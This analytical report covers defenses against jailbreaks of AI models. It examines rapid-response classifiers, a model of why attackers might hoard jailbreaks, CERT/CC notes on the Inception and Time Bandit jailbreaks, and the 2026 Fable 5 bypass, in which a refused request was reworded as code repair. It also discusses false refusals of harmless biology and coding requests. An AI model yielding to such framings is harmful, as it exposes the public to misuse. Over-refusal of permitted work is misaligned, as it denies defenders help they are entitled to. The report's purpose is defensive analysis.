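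The report also gives figures for the increase in false refusals, which Peng and colleagues left vague. On a set of difficult biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% before the update to 21.5% after it. Even the earlier rate was a problem for biologists. Anthropic thinks that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably reduce false refusals.

Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic allows up to ten days for this kind of fix and weeks to months for attacks that need a new type of defense. The Fable 5 classifier of June 2026 took under three weeks. In 2025, Anthropic expected that anyone searching the internet would find a highly effective universal jailbreak for its protected models on at most 10 to 20% of days.

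In a later study, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if a developer keeps repeating the loop. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector trained on its own earlier decisions, so no one had to label the new prompts.

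This works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless prompt, it will train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The system caught some new attacks that the first detector missed, but it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert staff. They assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, which was reasonable for prompts shared on websites in 2023 but is much less reasonable for a determined attacker.

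Two other projects try to shorten or avoid the wait for an example. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters blocked as few as 12% of attacks of a kind missing from their training data. Its own filter flags prompts that look unfamiliar and then trains on them, and it typically needed two updates to block a new attack completely. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a filter with an attacking model that continually generates new jailbreaks, and the filter caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine test sets. This approach lets developers train a filter before any real attack arrives, but only against the jailbreaks the attacking model generates.

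The loop also gives attackers some influence over the filter. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who submits doctored examples can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

### 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers

The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 depend less on captured attacks, because Cunningham and colleagues trained them on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to block. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

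CNAS described this result as zero universal jailbreaks, which is true if "universal" means working on all eight questions. The paper's own definition requires only a majority. Testers found a vulnerability that worked on more than five questions, so by that definition the count is arguably one.

The numbers are also too small to show that the final system was harder to break than the previous one, which used two classifiers in sequence and no probe. Testers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous system in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would produce 1.7 on average. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, testers would find one or none almost half the time in a system that was no better. There is far stronger evidence that the final system takes much less computing power to run and rarely refuses harmless requests.

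None of the five attacks from the reward program got the earlier system to answer all eight questions in detail, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no comparable expert result, good or bad, for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues also found that attacks can get through because of ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, which retraining a classifier would not fix.

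CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method in February 2026 that refines an attack using only a model's responses, and that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's January system have different safeguards, so this result doesn't show whether Anthropic's system would have withstood a similar attack. CNAS adds that developers often respond to stronger attacks by making filters more cautious, which blocks more harmless requests.

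### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

To train a fix from examples, a developer needs at least one example of the jailbreak. It can get one from a tester, a public forum or its own logs, but not from an attacker who has found a jailbreak and hasn't used it. The blog essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers have a reason to wait, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and fix, and a later model will be able to do more for anyone who can still get past its safeguards.

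The essay turns this into a small model. Suppose that a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months, and that the value of misusing the best available model grows by one unit every τ months, starting from one unit today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or no wait if the result is negative. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling. Waiting then gives an attacker a higher expected value if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of one year, the best wait is 13 months, and the expected value is 1.9 times that of using the jailbreak immediately. With a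 half-life of one month, immediate use has the highest expected value.

The conclusion depends on the half-life of private jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 show that some public prompts kept working on dated versions for months, but developers have become faster at fixing jailbreaks since. The essay compares jailbreaks with secret software flaws and cites an estimate that those flaws last about five years. Companies replace AI models much more often than that, so a jailbreak would have to keep working on each new model to last as long.

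The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak once, at a time of their choosing, and leaves out how the risk of exposure affects that choice. An attacker who could use the jailbreak unnoticed would do better to use it both now and later. Waiting makes sense only if use is likely to expose the jailbreak, so better monitoring gives attackers a stronger reason to save their best techniques. Safeguards that improve regardless of use give them a reason to act sooner. A developer that does both can't easily tell whether a month with few observed attacks means that its defenses are working or that attackers are waiting.

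There is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are, but gives no example. At least one criminal used jailbreaks instead of saving them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. But known cases are a biased sample, because attackers who successfully save a jailbreak don't appear in the news.

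Attackers can develop a jailbreak on a model they have downloaded, so their failed attempts don't appear in the logs of the developer whose system they plan to target. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic judged private jailbreaks an unlikely route to a chemical or biological weapon. An attacker would have to find one well before everyone who looks for jailbreaks to earn rewards or post them publicly. A buyer on the black market would need a seller who had kept the jailbreak from anyone willing to report it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also expects such an attacker to need repeated help. It estimates dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give it time to detect the attacker through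 monitoring.

The first part of this argument conflicts somewhat with the company's own test results. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. If so few people can find a universal jailbreak, another of them may be unlikely to find the same one soon. The argument about monitoring is stronger, but it applies to projects that need prolonged help from a model. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer can do serious damage, and some cyberattacks may need only a short period of access.

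Developers also can't count on a jailbreak making the model too confused to help. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied partly on jailbroken models losing ability, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lose less. This makes a saved jailbreak more valuable on a later model, and the essay's argument depends on this.

Anthropic pays outside firms to monitor black markets for jailbreaks, and says it would reconsider its rewards if universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. In 2025 it offered up to $26,000, which is about $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find. A higher price elsewhere would be some evidence that people are withholding jailbreaks, but it would not be evidence about attackers who neither buy nor sell them.

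## The "Inception" jailbreak, reported fixed in 2025 and working again in 2026

By March 2025, David Kuszmar, a researcher who looks for jailbreaks, had reported a technique he called Inception to an organization that passes reports of security flaws on to the companies responsible. The technique worked on eight chat services, and some of the companies reportedly changed their services to stop it. In late 2026, Kuszmar claimed that the same prompts worked on Anthropic's Claude again.

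Inception is related to the DAN prompts. The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, then another scene inside it where the safeguards don't apply, and continues the conversation there.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Kuszmar reported Inception to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC finds the right people at each company, gives them the report, sets a publication date and writes a public note, but it can't force a company to fix anything. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors the notes.

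In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to investigate and fix it, and then the details are published whether or not a fix is ready. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which gives attackers a working method before anyone has had time to fix the flaw, and telling only the vendor, in which case a fix may take years and customers may never hear of the problem.

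A coordinator is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer. Kuszmar had this problem with Time Bandit, a ChatGPT jailbreak he found in November 2024. EM360Tech reported that he tried to reach OpenAI and government officials and got no adequate response. He eventually reported the jailbreak through CERT/CC, according to SC Media.

A coordinator also helps when one flaw affects many companies, because a fix at one company doesn't protect the others. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported in early 2025 that two role-play jailbreaks no longer worked on ChatGPT but still worked on R1, then a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

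The process suits software that customers install. The vendor releases a repaired version with a new number, the public note lists the vulnerable versions, and customers check whether theirs is listed. But the vendor of a chat service makes the change on its own servers, and people who use the app often don't know which model version they are talking to.

### What the note on Inception contains

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, covers Inception and a jailbreak that Jacob Liddle reported, in which the user begins by asking the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025. It notified Meta on March 18 and X, which it lists as the vendor of the chatbot Grok, on April 8. It published the note on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice,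 Meta 38 and X 17.

The note's text lists eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked everywhere, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach made an attack more likely.

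In the note's only sentence about a fix, CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and had "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". It didn't name the vendors or describe the changes.

The table below the text doesn't support that sentence. It lists seven vendors, but not Microsoft. Six have the status "Unknown", and CERT/CC says it has received no statement from them. The only statement comes from DeepSeek, and it doesn't mention any change the company had made. DeepSeek's status for Inception is "Not Affected", although the text names its service among the affected ones. Its status for Liddle's jailbreak is "Unknown".

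DeepSeek's statement, dated March 27, partly explains the contradiction. The company had evidently received an example in which its model seemed to reveal its system prompt and some internal parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and no real information had leaked, so it considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, and promised to keep improving the model's security. "Not affected" seems to mean that DeepSeek found no flaw in its system's design, but most readers would take it to mean that Inception doesn't work on DeepSeek.

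DeepSeek's distinction resembles OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program, which was that they are not discrete bugs. The distinction is reasonable for engineers, since there may be no single faulty component to repair, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether the service will give out dangerous instructions. DeepSeek had also released R1 as an open-weight model, so changes to its own service could not affect downloaded copies.

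The contradiction is sharper in the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note, which security teams can use to check automatically whether a flaw affects products they use. The title of the Inception entry names Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as vulnerable, but the entry's only product status lists DeepSeek's products as not affected. A program that relied on the status field would find one unaffected vendor and no affected ones. CERT/CC warns in the file that the advisory is limited, mainly identifies vendors instead of products, and supports only the statuses "affected" and "not affected", so the six "unknown" statuses don't appear in it.

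CERT/CC also did not assign the record a CVE identifier, the standard number security teams use to track a flaw, and left its severity scores blank.

The note shows that somebody reported a technique that worked on eight services. At least seven vendors had notice of it by known dates, so none of the seven can plausibly claim that it first heard of Inception from the press. But the note doesn't give model versions or describe any test after the vendors' changes, and CERT/CC last revised it four days after publication, so users can't learn from it whether the model they have today resists Inception. "Unknown" means only that CERT/CC has no status from the vendor, which may have fixed the problem thoroughly or not at all.

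Customers who pin a dated version also can't tell whether a fix reached them, because "altered services" could mean a new filter or a new model version.

### The earlier note on Time Bandit

The same contradiction appears in CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), the note on the Time Bandit jailbreak. The user sets a conversation in a historical period and gradually moves toward forbidden subjects, while the model remains confused about what year it is. Time Bandit partly resembles the past-tense rewording that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied, but it needs several messages. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published the note 45 days later, on January 30, 2025.

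CERT/CC stated in the text that "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability" and quoted a spokesperson. But its table lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown", with no statement received. So a vendor may have commented on a jailbreak even if the table shows no statement from it. Perhaps the table includes only what vendors enter through CERT/CC's system. If so, Anthropic's "Unknown" in the Inception note is very weak evidence that Anthropic did nothing, and CERT/CC may have had unpublished grounds for writing "altered services".

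OpenAI's spokesperson thanked the reporter and wrote that the company was constantly working to make its models more robust, but didn't describe any change aimed at Time Bandit.

The Time Bandit note is better in one respect, because CERT/CC described its own test. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, displayed a message that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. Some check had flagged the prompt, but that didn't stop the answer. This looks like an ordinary software bug, which OpenAI could have fixed without retraining the model. But that fix would stop only the prompts that the check already flagged, and a user who kept carefully to the historical setting could avoid being flagged.

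CERT/CC revised the note on July 27, 2026, and added a link to a new article by Kuszmar. It didn't add a new test, and it left the sentence about OpenAI's mitigation unchanged. That sentence was by then a year and a half old, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the current ChatGPT.

### Kuszmar's account of "resolved"

The new article, Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on July 14, 2026. Kuszmar described several jailbreaks that he had found worked on nearly all the major language models. He argued that companies should slow deployment and be more open, and that society needs large-scale research on the safety of these models before depending on them further.

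The claim that Inception works again comes from iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), which the Greek technology site published on December 5. It reports that the researcher, working with CERT/CC staff, found seven jailbreaks that got models to give recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine, and advice on building a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the seven worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

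A few days before Anthropic went public, he retried Inception on Claude, and the same prompts still worked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the share sale on November 24, so he probably ran this test that month, about 19 months after CERT/CC's note. He complains that Anthropic didn't answer his messages.

This is one person's claim in a secondhand report, and Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly. Kuszmar is campaigning for slower deployment, so he has a reason to publicize failures, but he is also the person best able to repeat his own prompts exactly. However, the fixed templates in Franco's tests almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Those results may not apply to Inception, which develops over several messages, but they are a reason to want details before accepting that a well-known 2025 prompt defeats a current Claude model.

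"Resolved" is also ambiguous. Anthropic could have used it after retraining a model, changing a filter, or deciding that the report needed no further work. Kuszmar's complaint is strongest if the company had told him that the prompts no longer worked. CERT/CC's note contains no statement from Anthropic, so we can't tell from it what the company meant.

According to iGuRu.gr, he argues that even the most basic blocklist would have caught the prompts. A blocklist would stop an exact copy, but the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 showed that a few typing errors can get a prompt past a safeguard that reacts to familiar wording. Anthropic may therefore have decided that a blocklist wasn't worth having. His argument still has some merit, because if the original text works, the deployment he tested lacks even the weakest kind of fix.

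He also connects the unanswered reports with incidents in which Claude agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into outside computer systems. Those incidents are a different kind of failure from a user talking a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, and the return of Inception wouldn't be evidence about what caused them.

### Four explanations

Anthropic may have released a new version of Claude that lacks the fix. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all came out after CERT/CC's note. If Anthropic stopped Inception in 2025 through refusal training, every later version had to learn the same refusal from its own training data, and if the data left it out, the jailbreak would work again. Newer models aren't always harder to misuse. The Hacker News cited a test by the security company SplxAI in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor GPT-4o to go off topic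 and allow deliberate misuse under the same system prompt. The jailbreak could also have returned with no change to the weights if Anthropic had blocked it with a classifier and later loosened that classifier to reduce false refusals.

Kuszmar may instead have reached a different deployment from the one Anthropic fixed, or a different model within the same app, since blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker Claude. This kind of confusion arose in June 2026, when Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, SecurityWeek reported.

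Chance could also explain both reports without any change to the model, especially since the conversation runs to several messages. Even if the user sends identical prompts each time, the model's replies vary, so the later prompts arrive in a different conversation. Suppose Inception works only if the model complies at three steps, and it complies half the time at each. The whole sequence then works one time in eight. An employee who tries it twice has a 77% chance, or (7/8)², of seeing it fail both times, and may honestly mark the report as resolved. A researcher who tries it ten times has a 74% chance, or 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, of succeeding at least once, and may honestly report that it still works.

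Or the fix may never have covered what Kuszmar tried in November, in which case the jailbreak had never stopped working for some requests. If Anthropic trained on the requests in his report, Claude may have learned to refuse those but still answered others inside the same fictional scenes. The subject of the requests could also matter. The classifiers for which Anthropic has published detailed results focus on chemical and biological weapons, and the Fable 5 classifier of June 2026 dealt with a cyber jailbreak. Requests about petrol bombs or methamphetamine probably depend more on refusal training.

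Kuszmar and Anthropic may also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, already public information. A researcher who counts any answer to a forbidden question as a success can disagree with a company that counts only dangerous answers, even when both are judging the same conversation.

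### A test that would separate them

A tester would need Kuszmar's exact prompts and the version of Claude that Anthropic had in service when it marked the report as resolved, together with its filters. The tester would run the full sequence on that version and on the version that Kuszmar used in November, starting a new conversation each time, and would then repeat the newer version's test through other interfaces. The requests should include those in the original report and some on other subjects. The explanations predict different results:

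| Explanation | Version that Anthropic marked as fixed | Newer version, same interface | Newer version, other interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer version lacks the fix | Almost never works | Often works | Often works |
| The deployments differ | Almost never works | Almost never works | Often works on at least one |
| Chance | Works occasionally | Works about as often | Works about as often |
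| The fix never covered the case | Often works, on some requests only | Often works, on the same requests | Often works, on the same requests |

More than one explanation could be true. A fix could have covered only some subjects in 2025 and then been missing from a later version, and the results would then be a mixture of two rows.

A test needs enough tries that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, there is a less than 5% chance that 60 tries will all fail, so 60 failures are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Two or three failures are almost no evidence. The tester should also send the forbidden requests without the jailbreak, in case the model answers them anyway, and should choose the rule for judging answers before seeing any.

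Companies already do parts of this routinely. 0DIN, a security company, reruns its catalogue of known jailbreaks on new Claude models, which can reveal that an old technique works on a new version. Comparing the results with 2025 is harder. An outsider can test the old version only if Anthropic still offers it, and the filters around it may have changed since then. Anthropic could run the whole test if it has kept the weights and the filter settings. It might not need to if it still has its logs, because it could look up which model version and filters handled Kuszmar's conversations in November.

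## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: withdrawal, a new classifier and return

Anthropic hasn't publicly explained what it did about Inception, but it has published a detailed account of how it fixed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got the model to find security flaws in software after it had refused a more direct request. The US government responded with an order that kept the model offline for almost three weeks.

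### The safeguards at launch

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. The two models share their weights, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's ability to attack computer systems. Mythos 5 is far better at this than Anthropic's earlier public models. In one test, models had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

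Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the design of Anthropic's January classifiers, in which a probe passes suspicious traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and automatically generated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that staff could study jailbreaks afterward.

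The classifiers don't always act on the first message. On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, it goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's Messages API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to answer. A false refusal that would be a minor annoyance in the app can therefore cause an outright failure in a customer's product.

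### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass soon after finding it, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

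Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. The written order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

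The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could have blocked users abroad by their location, but that wouldn't have excluded foreigners in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality and the order took effect immediately, so it shut out everyone, including American users, whom the order didn't mention. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

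CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed the underlying powers for systems that people use over the internet. But the order worked within hours, faster than any retrained classifier could have, because Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models controlled every public deployment.

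### Was it a jailbreak?

The administration argued that a credible partner had shown that the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could fail, and that Anthropic had declined to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

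Officials had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success was reporting that those safeguards had failed.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix the problem. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic didn't have time for a proper fix, because it needs hours or days to retrain, evaluate and deploy a classifier. It might have been able to lower a blocking threshold in time, but otherwise its only option was to withdraw the model.

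Anthropic's complaint that it had received only verbal evidence is less persuasive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company also said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic described the technique as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

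The best outside description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their request for a security review, so they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

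Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because people who defend software need a model that repairs a flaw, explains why the repair matters and writes a test to confirm it. She wrote that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that a developer can't block them without making the model worse at fixing code. Blocking them also wouldn't stop attackers, who could use foreign or open-weight models. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, though by her account the other signatories hadn't read the paper.

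Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which complicates her description. The two accounts may refer to the same thing, because a test of a repair can be almost the same program as an attack. To confirm that a repair works, a script has to send the software the input that used to break it, and anyone who has the script can run it against a computer that doesn't have the repair.

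A rule for safeguards therefore has to allow some steps of normal defensive work and block others. A list that Anthropic published in July classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that its classifiers aren't meant to block, and developing exploits as a high-risk use that they are meant to block. Amazon's technique began with repairing flaws and, in at least one case, ended close to developing an exploit.

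The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed with Moussouris that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down. The safeguard did fail in one sense, though, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers described it differently. Moussouris's argument better supports a different conclusion, that Anthropic should never have set the safeguard to refuse the first request.

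### What the weaker models showed

Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. A more informative test would be whether Fable 5 still helped when the same technique was applied to well-defended software, where Mythos 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes covered only the flaws in the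 report.

The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a fear that an organization in China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users the government had already approved, and that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. These explanations rely largely on unnamed officials. If they are right, no change to Fable 5's classifiers could have met all of the government's concerns.

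Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On June 26 the government let certain US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

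### The safety margin, row by row

Anthropic explained both the bypass and Fable 5's many false refusals with a diagram of its safety margin. The diagram arranges requests along a line from benign to ambiguous (such as looking for security flaws) to clearly harmful (such as building a chain of exploits).

Row A shows an ordinary model. Its classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, along with a margin of benign ones next to them. Row B represents Fable 5, for which Anthropic widened the margin by moving the boundary further into the benign requests. The classifier now misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones.

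The other three rows show jailbreaks. In row C, a minor jailbreak gets past the boundary but reaches only the margin, or sometimes the ambiguous area. In row D, a narrow jailbreak reaches one specific harmful behavior. In row E, a universal jailbreak reaches a class of them. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in row C.

A wide margin makes that outcome more likely. The classifier blocks more harmless requests, and getting any of them through can be reported as a jailbreak, so the number of reports can rise even while dangerous jailbreaks become harder. A researcher outside the company sees only that the model first refused and then complied, and can't tell from the conversation whether the blocked request was dangerous or just fell within the margin. This may be why Amazon and Anthropic judged the same outputs so differently.

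The row for Amazon's technique is also debatable. The technique looked for security flaws, which is the diagram's example of an ambiguous request. In July, Anthropic divided this activity by difficulty, treating the search for flaws that other available models can find as low-risk and largely within the margin, and the search for flaws that only Fable 5 could find as high-risk. The division is a sensible way to think about harm, but a classifier would struggle to apply it because a request to look for flaws reads the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find.

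### The new classifier and its 99%

Anthropic says the classifier it trained against the behavior in Amazon's report blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In most interfaces, the blocked request then goes to Opus 4.8, as with other blocks.

But Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same answer from an older model. This arrangement makes sense as a way to keep people from using Mythos-level abilities through Fable 5, but it does little to stop them from getting those particular answers.

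The 99% is a blocking rate for one known technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or the kinds of code in them. It also doesn't say how often the old classifier blocked the same requests, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Anthropic doesn't define a case, which could be a single message or the whole process of several manual steps. The figure also doesn't cover a user who keeps trying.

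More importantly, the 99% figure doesn't cover variants of the jailbreak, and variants had weakened both OpenAI's 2023 safeguard and the retrained classifiers of Peng and colleagues. Amazon's technique would be especially easy to vary because it was an ordinary request that programmers word in many ways. A classifier could score 99% after learning only the wording in the report. If it learned to block the request in any wording, it would also block many of those programmers.

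The cases that get through may not all be dangerous. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and it includes no numbers. It also covers the earlier safeguards, which had let Amazon's requests through.

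The blocking rate also has to be weighed against false refusals. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but didn't give a figure. Even a small increase could affect many people. If 100 out of 100,000 code-repair requests came from attackers using the technique, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would block 99 attacks and 1,998 harmless requests. Harmless requests would then make up about 95% of those blocked.

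In June, Moussouris had claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She later wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense", and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5 as an alternative. The 99% figure is evidence against her first June claim, at least for the original technique. Anthropic's admission supports the second, though neither she nor Anthropic measured how much defensive work the new classifier slowed down. For people who use Anthropic's apps, the classifier's effect is often a weaker answer instead of no answer.

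### "No universal jailbreak" and the British results

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and on June 30 it repeated that nobody had discovered one. Yet the UK AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about cyberattacks, in areas including the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The institute's own summary is in the Anthropic system card, along with several other tests:

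| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably a complete one |
| Public reward program | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
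| Private reward program | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one strategy to the launch safeguards | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

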